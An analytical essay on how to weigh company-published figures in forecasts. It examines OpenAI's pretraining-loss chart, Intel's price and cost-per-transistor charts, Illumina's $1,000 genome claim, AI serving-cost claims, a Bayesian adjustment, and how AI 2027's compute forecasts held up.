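During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers track this with loss, or log-perplexity, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over a test text. A lower loss is better. On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a 2026 model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the 2026 model.

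*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. A model with a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months at the faster rate and in 2.7 years at the slower one.

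With that much at stake, it matters that OpenAI chose the test text, the models and the moment of publication.

The test text is part of OpenAI's own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki says he chose it because it is what OpenAI relies on most, which makes it less likely that he chose it to make the results look good. But a company that puts more effort into programming can reduce its models' loss on code faster than on other text. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

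The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also matter, if OpenAI didn't correct for it. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model has about 5% more loss per token. That would turn 0.90 into 0.95, a big shift compared with progress of 0.022 a year. The shift would hide real improvement in the slow years and make the later acceleration look sharper than it was.

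OpenAI published results for 13 models. If it trained others that disappointed and left them out, the curve shows its successes rather than its average run. OpenAI also published the chart at a favorable time. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss, so the same chart a year earlier would have shown hardly any progress. Still, OpenAI included the flat years along with the good one, which makes the series much more informative than a single percentage for 2026 would have been.

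The faster rate may also come from a backlog of gains. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI's contribution to its research, which fits gw's explanation fairly well. If gw is right, extrapolating 0.156 a year would treat a one-time gain as a continuing trend.

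Even a perfectly measured loss doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining, so a forecaster who followed loss alone would have missed the rise of reasoning models. Kaplan compared losses with scores on a general index of AI capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in the same post, less than a month after OpenAI's. This is roughly what Grossman and Milgrom would predict, since one company's disclosure makes its rivals' silence more conspicuous. That pressure is weaker when the audience can't rank the results. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief says different labs' losses aren't directly comparable because the labs use different test texts and tokenizers. Unless the companies agree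 to test their models on the same text, a lab with a poor score can therefore withhold it and argue that the scores aren't comparable.

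## Earlier tests of company claims: microprocessors and genome sequencing

AI companies have published figures like these for only a few years, too short a time to show how well they hold up, but two older industries have longer records. Intel, for decades the dominant maker of processors for personal computers, published list prices and occasional charts of its manufacturing costs, and economists have compared both with price indexes. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, announced in 2014 that it had brought the cost of reading a human genome below $1,000. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) was tracking the same cost at the laboratories it funded.

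### Intel's list prices

In the early 2000s, Intel cut its chips' list prices steeply as newer models came out. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within four quarters. The share fell to about 60% for chips introduced from 2004 to 2009, and to about 20% for later chips.

This mattered for the official US producer price index, which follows the prices of chips already on sale. The index fell by 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne and colleagues built a hedonic index that held benchmark performance constant, and it fell by 42% a year. At those rates, a given level of performance would cost 78% of its original price after four years according to the official index, and 11% according to theirs.

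Until 2004 the official index fell even faster than the hedonic indexes, but it later fell more slowly, so a correction worked out in 2003 would have adjusted forecasts in the wrong direction by 2013.

Nobody outside Intel knows why the list prices went flat. Intel may have decided to earn more from its older chips, or it may have kept cutting prices privately and stopped updating the list. Either change would make older chips' list prices a poor guide, so Byrne and colleagues used only prices from each chip's first four quarters on sale.

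### Flamm's objections

The economist Kenneth Flamm collected Intel's price sheets for two decades and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. His *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020) built a hedonic index that holds many technical features constant, such as clock speed, number of cores, memory and power use. The table gives yearly price falls.

| Period | Official index | Flamm, matched models | Flamm, hedonic |
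|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001 to April 2004 | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| April 2004 to January 2006 | 25% | 11% | 10% |
| January 2006 to January 2009 | 29% | 32% | 35% |
| January 2009 to November 2010 | 11% | 6% | 13% |
| November 2010 to July 2014 | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Both studies find that prices fell fast until 2004, and Flamm agrees that Intel's list prices then became much less responsive. But Flamm's index of constant-quality chip prices nearly stops falling after 2010, while the other study's index falls by more than 40% a year throughout.

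Flamm objects to using a benchmark score as the only measure of quality. A score may capture what a chip is worth to its user, but features such as memory also affect what the chip costs to make, and omitting them can bias the estimated price change. In a simulated market where the true price fall was $10, a regression that controlled only for speed estimated a fall of $75.

Relying on launch prices is another weakness, because a new processor sells in low volumes for its first three to five quarters, as Intel's own expert told the European Commission in an antitrust case. But launch prices don't seem to explain the disagreement. Flamm cites work by Sawyer and So, who also used only launch prices but added technical features to the regression, and found a much slower decline.

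Flamm also looked for hidden discounts by comparing list prices with internet retail prices for 163 Intel chips between 2000 and 2010. The relationship between the two didn't change after 2006, which is some evidence that list prices hadn't diverged from actual prices. But the data end just as list prices were entering their flattest period, and they don't include the prices in large computer makers' private contracts.

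Byrne and colleagues reply, with good reason, that a list of technical features can miss performance gains. Clock speed stopped rising after 2004 because faster chips overheated, and Intel improved performance in other ways. Flamm's regression also gives each chip design its own price level. If a new design does more work than an old one but sells at the same price, the regression attributes the difference to the design, and the index doesn't fall. That probably helps explain why Flamm's hedonic and matched-model indexes are so close.

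List prices and benchmark scores allow a rough check without either regression. Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and that benchmark performance rose by 29% a year after 2004. Together, these rates imply that the price of a unit of performance fell by about 31% a year. With Flamm's slowest measure of performance growth, 17% a year for running one ordinary program at a time, the decline is 24%. The periods don't match exactly, and companies mostly benchmark their better chips. Still, there is reason to think that, for forecasting how much computing a dollar buys, the official 6% was much too low and 42% may be too high.

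### Intel's cost per transistor

Intel also told its shareholders how fast its own costs were falling. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip, and Moore's law is the observation that the number on a chip doubles about every two years. Each new manufacturing process, which the industry names by a length in nanometres, packs them more tightly. Intel showed investors a chart of its cost per transistor in 2012 and another in 2015. Flamm read the values off both charts, and they give these falls from one process to the next:

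| New process | First product | 2012 chart | 2015 chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | early 2006 | 51% | 29% |
| 45 nm | late 2007 | 44% | 29% |
| 32 nm | early 2010 | 36% | 29% |
| 22 nm | spring 2012 | 37% | 27% |
| 14 nm | autumn 2014 | | 38% |
| 10 nm | late 2019 | | 41% (forecast) |

On the 2012 chart, Intel's cost per transistor fell 8.9-fold between early 2004 and spring 2012, or 23% a year. On the 2015 chart it fell 3.8-fold over the same years, or 15% a year. Intel had revised its past figures for processes it had been using for up to a decade.

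The revision also changed the apparent trend. The 38% fall for the 14 nm process looks like continued slower progress when compared with the older falls on the 2012 chart, but like an acceleration when compared with the revised ones. Versions of the 2015 chart became Intel's main evidence that Moore's law was continuing at its historical pace.

Flamm thinks a change of definition is an important part of the explanation. Intel used to calculate transistor density by dividing a real chip's transistor count by its area. It apparently switched to a theoretical density based on its design rules, which ignores the extra space that real chips need for wiring. Flamm also found it puzzling that the area per transistor on the 2015 chart shrank by exactly 38% at every step from 130 nm to 22 nm. Real measurements would vary, so Intel may have filled in the older values from a long-run trend.

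The forecast for 10 nm got the timing wrong. If the process had arrived at the end of 2017, as Flamm's table assumes, a 41% fall in cost per transistor would have been about 15% a year. Flamm gives 21%, which would fit a launch a year earlier. Intel shipped its first commercial 10 nm processors in late 2019, so the annual fall was 9.7% even if the cost estimate was exactly right. As far as Flamm could tell, Intel published no new claims of falling cost per transistor after September 2017. A forecaster who averaged the published figures would therefore have left out the slowest decline.

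By then, Nvidia, AMD and other firms that design chips but pay someone else to make them were complaining that their costs had stopped falling at about 20 nm. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation for their graphics chips. Flamm suggests that Intel and its rivals could both have been right about their own costs. A set of the patterned masks used to print a chip cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. Intel could spread that cost over much larger production runs than smaller firms could.

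Intel may not have passed much of the saving on to its customers. From 2010 to 2014 the company's cost per transistor fell by 13% to 19% a year on the 2015 chart, while Flamm's price index for its chips fell by under 4%. In those years Intel told shareholders about its success in raising profit margins. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel had warned in 2006 that chip prices and costs can be a poor guide to the pace of the underlying technology, even over fairly long periods.

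Flamm concludes that the fall in manufacturing costs had slowed greatly over the previous decade and that the evidence for treating Intel as an exception is "shaky". Prices for DRAM, the standard memory chip, also suggest a slowdown. A Korean export price index for DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by about 2% a year until 2016. This evidence makes the manufacturing slowdown better established than Flamm's rate for processor prices, because a chip's performance can keep improving even when the cost of its transistors falls more slowly.

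### The $1,000 genome

On 14 January 2014, Illumina announced its HiSeq X Ten as the first system to sequence a human genome for less than $1,000 (Illumina, 2014). The system was a set of at least ten machines with a starting price of $10 million, too expensive for most laboratories, according to MIT Technology Review's *Does Illumina Have the First $1,000 Genome?* (2014). No customer had one yet, so the cost per genome was a projection.

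The company's breakdown, as Genetic Literacy Project's *The $1000 human genome* (2014) reported it, adds up to $999. NHGRI publishes a list of what its own series covers, so a reader can compare the two:

| Item | Illumina's $1,000 | NHGRI's series |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals for the machines | $797 | included |
| Cost of the machines | $137, spread over four years | included, spread over three years |
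| Labour | up to $65 | included, with administration and management |
| Electricity and other overheads | left out | included |
| Initial data processing, sending data to a public database | not listed | included |
| Assembling the genome and interpreting it | not listed | left out |

Illumina's figure was so close to $1,000 that small changes in the accounting could push it over. The company assumed that a laboratory would sequence 18,000 genomes a year. Vence's *$1,000 Genome at Last?* reports that it spread the equipment cost over four years, so $10 million of equipment was divided among 72,000 genomes, or about $139 each. Using NHGRI's three years instead raises the equipment cost to $185 per genome and the total to $1,047. With four years but half as many samples, the total would be about $1,140. To get the advertised cost, a laboratory had to spend about $72 million over the four years.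 Dark Daily, citing an analysis in *Nature*, notes that Illumina also left out overheads such as electricity.

Illumina sells the chemicals, so it also set the largest number in the breakdown. About 80% of the $1,000 was a price that Illumina charged its customers, including its profit. The price of a genome could therefore fall because of a better machine, a lower markup on chemicals, or both.

NHGRI's series stood at $4,008 in January 2014, four times the announced cost, and had risen to $5,731 by that October. It then fell from $4,211 in April 2015 to $1,363 in July. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, attribute this fall to the arrival of Illumina's new machines. The series first went below $1,000 in November 2019, at $989, almost six years after the announcement.

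Illumina was right that its machines would make sequencing much cheaper. On a log scale, nearly 80% of the gap between $4,008 and $1,000 had closed by July 2015, mostly when the funded laboratories began using the new machines. The cost was then still 36% above $1,000, and it took more than four years to fall the rest of the way. Different definitions could explain some of that remaining gap, since NHGRI warns that its data record what laboratories have spent, while companies often quote what a new machine should cost to run. Machines that weren't always full could explain some of it too, but the published figures don't allow a precise split.

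Illumina's other figures also showed prices falling sooner than NHGRI's did. Illumina (2011) offered to sequence genomes for $4,000 each in orders of 50 or more, when NHGRI's series was between about $10,000 and $17,000. A customer with 50 samples could buy at Illumina's price, so for that customer it was the better guide. NHGRI's figure was an average cost at a few laboratories, some of them presumably using older machines. In a marketing leaflet, Illumina put the fall in price from the start of 2009 to the end of 2014 at 200-fold, while NHGRI's costs fell 59-fold between January 2009 and January 2015. The fall from NHGRI's 2009 cost to the announced $1,000 is 233-fold, so Illumina probably used its own target as the end point.

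In January 2017, Illumina (2017) introduced another machine that it expected would "one day" cut the cost to $100. NHGRI's figure for May 2022, the last month in the table, was $562.

### What the two cases can support

Neither case gives forecasters a single correction to apply to every company figure. Intel's list prices made progress look too slow, if Byrne and colleagues are broadly right. Intel's two cost charts disagreed by a factor of 2.3 over eight years. Illumina's $1,000 figure was a quarter of the outside figure when it was announced and about three-quarters of it 18 months later.

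A company's announcements can also give the right rate of decline even when the level is wrong. Illumina's figures for sequencing a genome, $4,000 in May 2011 and $1,000 in January 2014, imply a fall by a factor of 1.7 a year. NHGRI's figures fell by the same factor from April 2011 to January 2014, although they were about four times as high at both ends. The agreement is partly luck, since starting NHGRI's series in July 2011 lowers the factor to about 1.5, and Illumina's first figure was a price while its second was a projected cost.

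Extrapolating from an outside series is also unsafe. Carrying the factor of 1.7 forward to May 2022 predicts a genome for about $13 from Illumina's figures and about $54 from NHGRI's, but the real figure was ten times the NHGRI prediction. NHGRI's series did make the problem easier to notice, because it had a new value almost every quarter and those values hardly fell between April 2012 and October 2014. Illumina's two announcements, in May 2011 and January 2014, did not show this pause.

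NHGRI's definition isn't perfectly fixed either. It calculates the cost of a genome, rather than recording what an actual one cost, by multiplying the cost of a million letters of DNA by the size of the genome and by the number of times a machine has to read each letter, which is 6 for the old technology and 10 or 30 for the newer ones. When the laboratories changed technology in January 2008, the cost per genome fell 2.3-fold in three months. Because the new machines had to read each letter more times, the cost per letter must have fallen at least 3.9-fold, and a company selling them could truthfully have advertised that bigger number. But NHGRI publishes the rule, so anyone can redo the calculation. The table also appears to contain a copying error, since the entries for August and November 2016 are identical to those for July and October 2015.

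A series like this is hard to set up without some power over the companies or laboratories involved. NHGRI could collect detailed costs because it was paying for the work, under agreements that gave its staff a say in how the laboratories reported. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had no such power over microprocessor companies, and in 2015 it stopped publishing its microprocessor price index, apparently over confidentiality. When one company dominates a market, a price index can reveal that company's prices. The market for leading AI models has only a few more sellers.

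The microprocessor and genome-sequencing cases both come from hardware industries and are well known partly because the company's figures disagreed with the outside record. Cases where a company's number was right are studied less, so these two can't show how often companies mislead. A genome is also a much better unit of measurement than a level of AI capability, because its length doesn't change from year to year.

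Of these lessons, the one about list prices applies most directly to AI. Zhu found the same mechanism there, at similar rates. Prices fell 7% a year for matched models and 40% on the hedonic index, compared with 6% and 42% for Intel's chips. The dispute over those chips is also relevant, because Zhu too measures quality with benchmark scores. Economists who had the same processor price lists and years of hindsight still couldn't agree on whether a benchmark score was enough to measure quality.

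## Putting a company figure into a forecast

Forecasters have to choose a rate before economists settle arguments like that one, and the choice matters more with every year they extend it. Take something that costs $1,000 today. Its cost in five years depends on which published rate the forecaster applies:

| Rate | Log fall a year | Total fall in five years | $1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, list price of the same model | 0.07 | 1.4-fold | $705 |
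| Zhu, list price at constant capability | 0.51 | 13-fold | $78 |
| Alphabet, Gemini serving unit cost (78%) | 1.51 | 1,900-fold | 52 cents |
| Emberson and Roodman, lowest price of a fixed score (13 times a year) | 2.56 | 370,000-fold | 0.3 cents |

All four rates could be correct, because they measure different quantities. If a forecaster needs the average price of a given capability but uses the rate for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, they will overstate the five-year fall in price by a factor of about 29,000.

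The choice of quantity deserves more care than whether Alphabet exaggerated, because an exaggeration would cause a smaller error. If Gemini's unit cost really fell by 70% in 2025 rather than the announced 78%, extending the announced figure for five years would overstate the fall by a factor of 4.7. Even if the cost hadn't fallen at all, the error would be a factor of 1,900.

There is also little evidence that any of these rates will last five years. Zhu's data cover 18 months and Alphabet's figure covers one year. Roodman and Bye have rougher evidence that a rate of roughly 13-fold goes back to November 2021, but they leave open whether it will continue.

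### Errors in extending a rate

A cost can fall sharply once and then stop falling. Suppose half of Alphabet's 2025 improvement, in log terms, came from filling idle chips and other savings that Google can't repeat. Today's cost already includes those savings, so only the other half, 0.76 a year, continues. Over the next five years, the cost would then fall 44-fold instead of 1,900-fold.

Forecasters can also attach the wrong period to a correct percentage. Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report* says Google cut the cost of AI Overviews queries by 90% over 18 months. That is a factor of 4.6 a year, but a forecaster who mistakes the 90% for an annual figure will use a factor of 10. Over five years, the mistake turns a 2,200-fold fall into a 100,000-fold one.

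Nvidia's sales outlook can be misread in a similar way. BTW Media's *Nvidia sees 1tn AI chip market* points out that the company's earlier total of about $500 billion covers 2025–2026, while its total of at least $1 trillion covers 2025–2027. The total doubled, but the average per year rose by only about a third, from $250 billion to $333 billion.

A rate of price decline measured from a launch is too steep for later years. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached benchmark score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. At 75-fold a year, the price would fall more than two billion-fold in five years. If the logarithm of the annual rate instead declines steadily for two years and then stays at the lower level, the five-year fall is about 36,000-fold. For a score that models first reached two years ago, the 4.7-fold rate gives a 2,300-fold fall over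 the next five years, so the average rate of 13-fold a year would be far too high.

When prices fall in steps, a forecast depends on which steps the data include. Zhu's hedonic index fell by 0.81 in logs from February to December 2025, then rose by 0.05 over the next seven months. A forecaster who extended the 2025 rate for five years would have projected an 83-fold fall, while one who used only the 2026 rate would have projected a rise of about 50%. Using more months doesn't give a clear trend either. A version of the index that starts in February 2024 fell by just 0.26 a year, and its interval includes zero.

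Prices already reflect efficiency gains, so a forecaster can easily count those gains twice. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That fall combines the effects of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and stronger competition. A forecaster who multiplies it by their threefold yearly rate for algorithms counts algorithmic progress twice and overstates the fall over five years by a factor of 243.

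The 13-fold rate has the same problem. Roodman and Bye calculate that it is six times as fast as the fall in the price of compute. In log terms, the price of compute therefore falls by about 0.43 a year, a factor of 1.5. A forecast with its own hardware term should therefore use a factor of about 8.5 a year for everything else, which still includes changes in markup.

Using benchmark trends in a forecast can also lead to counting spending twice. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, improved only about half as fast with the cost of running the test held constant. The rest of the improvement came with higher spending per answer. A forecaster who extends the raw trend and then adds growing budgets for running models counts that spending twice.

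Finally, a fall in inference prices doesn't imply an equal fall in training costs. An older projection by CNAS, a Washington think tank, was that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. Using the 13-fold annual rate for inference instead would make the projected training cost after five years about 370 times lower. The two costs can even move in opposite directions, since a developer may spend more to train a small model for longer than usual because it will be cheaper to serve.

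### From a claim to an estimate

A forecaster can catch most of these errors by taking a claim through the same steps each time. Here they are for Alphabet's 78%:

1. Name the quantity the forecast needs. In this case it is the yearly change in what a typical large provider spends to serve a response of fixed length and quality.
2. Restate the claim in that unit as far as possible. A 78% fall is a log fall of 1.51, but Alphabet hasn't published enough to convert its unit into a response.
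3. List what is missing. Alphabet didn't give the unit, the costs it counted, the mix of models, the length of responses or the exact months it compared.
4. Estimate the direction of bias. If Alphabet chose its best figure, filled idle chips or moved work to smaller models, 78% is too high as a guide to later years. If customers moved to larger models, it may be too low.
5. Find an outside measure of the nearest thing. Nobody outside Google sees its serving costs, but rival hosts should sell open-weight models at close to cost.
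6. Weight the claim against the outside measure, and give it less weight the more is missing.

The fifth step requires some adjustments here. Gundlach and colleagues' threefold rate for open-weight models leaves out hardware. Adding back a hardware gain of about 30% a year makes it roughly fourfold, or 1.4 in natural logs. But that rate is for the best-value models. Across all the models in their data, the falls were smaller by almost a factor of two, which suggests a rate closer to twofold, or 0.7. A starting estimate of 1.0, or a factor of 2.7 a year, lies between the two.

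Some claims can't be used in the second step because they contain no number to restate. Pichai said, for example, that the cost of an AI Mode response had reached a record low. A forecaster can note that the cost fell and leave the claim out of the calculation.

### A worked update

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to weight a company's claim. The forecaster starts with a prior, an estimate made before seeing the claim, and moves it towards the claim by an amount that depends on how reliable each is. The numbers here are illustrative.

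The forecaster's prior for the log fall in cost has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, which allows for anything from a slight rise to a ninefold fall in a year. The company reports a log fall of 1.51. The forecaster expects such reports to overstate the typical improvement by 0.4, because companies choose which figures to publish. The overstatement was about this large in the earlier example, where a company announced the best of five products that share half of their variation.

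The report also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. An error of 0.4 from the undefined unit and one of 0.3 from everything else would combine to that amount, since independent errors add as squares. If both the prior and the error follow normal distributions, then:

corrected report = 1.51 − 0.4 = 1.11

weight on the report = 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.59

estimate = 1.0 + 0.59 × (1.11 − 1.0) ≈ 1.07

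That is a factor of 2.9 a year. If the forecaster had taken the report nearly at face value, assuming no overstatement and an error of only 0.05, the estimate would have been about 4.5. Over five years, the lower rate gives a fall of about 210-fold and the higher rate nearly 1,900-fold.

The report barely moved the estimate but narrowed the range. The standard deviation dropped from 0.6 to 0.38, so the 95% interval now runs from a 1.4-fold to a 6.2-fold fall per year. That is still very wide, because over five years it compounds to anything from a 5-fold to a 9,000-fold fall.

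The answer depends heavily on the assumed overstatement:

| Assumed overstatement, in logs | Estimated annual factor | Total fall if it lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (the report understates) | 4.1 | 1,200-fold |
| 0 | 3.7 | 680-fold |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 375-fold |
| 0.4 | 2.9 | 210-fold |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 115-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 64-fold |

Nobody has measured this number for AI companies. Doing so would require many company claims, each paired with a reliable outside measurement of the same quantity. Researchers can't substitute a number from the older industries, because Intel's and Illumina's figures erred in different ways.

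Even the direction of the error in a company's figure is uncertain. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much its AI development was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A company may prefer to look slower in a report about safety, but it has more reason to look fast on an earnings call.

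A forecaster who is unsure of the 0.4 can add that uncertainty to the error. If the overstatement has a standard deviation of 0.3, the combined error rises from 0.5 to 0.58 and the weight on the report falls to 0.51. The estimate stays at 2.9 because the corrected report was already close to the prior, but the interval widens to between 1.3 and 6.5.

Averaging four reports with independent errors would cut the random error from 0.5 to 0.25. But if all four companies had published their best figures, the average would still be 0.4 too high.

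The formula also produces estimates from claims that shouldn't be put into it. Bret Taylor's 100-fold fall in 18 months is a log fall of about 3.1 a year, and the same settings give an estimated 7.3-fold fall per year. But Taylor was comparing the list prices of a large model and a small one, so the result is almost no evidence of how unit cost changed. When a claim is this far from the prior, it's worth checking the unit. The prior also has to come from different evidence than the claim. A forecaster who had based it on Alphabet's earlier announcements would be counting the company's own claims twice.

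### Which evidence to use for each input

| Input | Best evidence | Next best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Audited accounts and share prospectuses | Company guidance for the current year | Totals of expected demand over several years |
| Stock of computing | Chip sales, converted with specifications | Data centre power that a company reports | Data centres that companies have only announced |
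| Hardware price-performance | Delivered throughput at prices buyers paid | Peak throughput at estimated prices | "Up to" claims for one workload |
| Training compute | The developer's count of operations or chip-hours | Outside estimates from a model's design or hardware | A trend extended from earlier models |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Outside studies that separate it from hardware and markup | A developer's record of pretraining loss | An executive's guess |
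| Serving unit cost | Chip-hours and units served, both published | Cost of revenue in a filing | A percentage with no defined unit |
| Price to users | Price per task, measured over time | List price at constant capability | Price per token of two hand-picked models |

The developer's own figure is the best one to use for training compute. Anthropic's figure for most of its 2026 models is conveniently below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California's law, but IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold ten times lower. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, which makes it less likely that the company published the figure to avoid the rules.

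Pretraining loss is a weaker measure of algorithmic efficiency, partly because it misses improvements from later training. It also falls when a developer uses more compute for pretraining, so a forecaster can't infer efficiency from it without knowing the compute used for each data point.

Estimates of the stock of computing usually use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts each chip by dividing its on-paper speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. This makes it easy to add up different chips, but the total measures peak throughput rather than how much work the chips deliver.

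Forecasters can also check the inputs against each other. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies rose by about 70% in 2025, while newly installed computing grew 2.7-fold. Dividing 2.7 by 1.7 suggests that a dollar bought 59% more computing than the year before. The same article puts the historical improvement in chips at about 30% a year. Faster chip progress could explain the gap, but so could cloud companies spending a larger share of their budgets on AI chips. A forecaster who treated the whole 59% as hardware progress would be assuming that this shift can continue indefinitely.

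### How forecasts of 2025 and 2026 used company figures

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. Its computing estimates came from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which took spending for 2025 directly from company announcements: $80 billion for Microsoft, $75 billion for Google, $100 billion for Amazon and $65 billion for Meta.

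Google's figure proved too low. Expansión's *Alphabet supera los 100,000 mdd en un solo trimestre por primera vez* (2025) reported that by late October Alphabet was planning to spend between $91 billion and $93 billion. It ended the year at $91.4 billion. Dean had assumed that 58% of the announced budget, or $44 billion, would go to AI servers. The same share of actual spending would be $53 billion, just under the maximum of about $55 billion implied by Alphabet's own breakdown. Dean's 58% may therefore have been about right, and most of the error may have come from the company's announcement.

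Alphabet raised its plan during 2026 too, from about $190 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Two years are too few to establish a rule, but they show that early-year guidance isn't always inflated.

Dean was more suspicious of suppliers' plans. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, planned to expand its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins AI chips to their memory, by a factor of 1.6 a year. Dean expected TSMC to double that capacity each year instead, then divided the growth factor by 1.2 because manufacturing was getting harder. The result was a factor of 1.65 a year, close to TSMC's plan.

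For chip efficiency, Dean used Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35-fold growth a year and checked it against Nvidia's products. From the H100 to Rubin, peak speed would rise sixfold in three years, but the area of silicon would rise 2.4-fold. Speed per unit of area would therefore rise 2.5-fold, or almost exactly 1.35-fold a year. Without correcting for area, Dean would have counted the extra silicon twice, first as an efficiency gain and again in the forecast of chip production.

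Dean forecast that the world would have a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold about 20 million by then, of which 12 million to 16 million were running. The forecast was therefore 10% too low for chips sold and 13% to 50% too high for chips in use. Chips sold is the closer match to what Dean counted.

That is a good result, but it came partly from two errors that offset each other. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 6.7 million at the start of the year. Dean started from 8.5 million and projected growth of only 2.1 times. The error in the growth rate matters more for later years. Two more years of tripling would take the stock from 20 million to 180 million by the end of 2027, whereas Dean forecast 100 million. The comparison also isn't fully independent, since Dean relied on Epoch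 AI's estimates for earlier years and Epoch AI thanks Dean for feedback on its article.

The power forecast was less accurate. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection, puts their capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Some of that capacity may have been unused, but Dean had assumed 0.75 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent in 2025, while Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI work out at about 1.1 kilowatts.

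The largest training run is much harder to score because companies keep the numbers secret. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project judged that growth in computing was mostly on pace, with the largest training run as the possible exception. Its best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computation than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it described its uncertainty as extremely wide.

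A forecast based on a simple trend would have been badly wrong about GPT-5. Each earlier GPT model had been about 100 times as large as the last, and continuing the pattern would have required 10<sup>27</sup> operations for GPT-5. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Checking the trend against OpenAI's hardware would have cast doubt on it beforehand. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a training run of that size would probably have occupied around half of the company's chips for three months, when OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

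An accurate company figure can mislead a forecaster if it is out of date. A survey run by AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median answer was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the total was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth implied by the median forecast to this newer figure gives about $22 billion, so the old starting point accounts for nearly half of the miss in log terms, and faster growth than people expected accounts for the rest.

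Forecasts made in 2026 use company figures in other ways. Goldman Sachs (2026) projected $7.6 trillion of spending on AI chips, data centres and power from 2026 to 2031. It started with its analysts' projections for Nvidia, assumed that Nvidia would take 75% of spending on computing, and used one Rubin chip, at $80,500 and 3,000 watts, for every year. Using the same chip throughout keeps disputed rates of improvement out of the forecast, but it also fixes the ratio of chip spending to power. If chips in 2031 cost twice as much per watt, the same spending on chips would need half as much power. The dollar total also doesn't show how much computing the money will buy. If computing per dollar improved by 30% a year, a dollar would buy 3.7 times as much after five years, and at 49% it would buy 7.3 times as much.

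Europe 2031 draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's numbers, so agreement between the two forecasts adds little evidence. Europe 2031 projects 370 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide by 2031, with growth slowing from 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times. For Europe's share, it adds up announced data centres and assumes that companies will build most of them, though it acknowledges that some may never be built.

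The forecast checks the world total without relying on those announcements. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and the forecast assumes that about 700 of these will exist by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI, they could produce enough chips between 2026 and 2031 to use 390 to 430 gigawatts. The projection is slightly below that limit.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of the leading labs' computing uses disclosures more directly. OpenAI reported data centre capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the 2025 figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using chip specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI rented. It got a broadly similar result by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16 billion by plausible rental prices.

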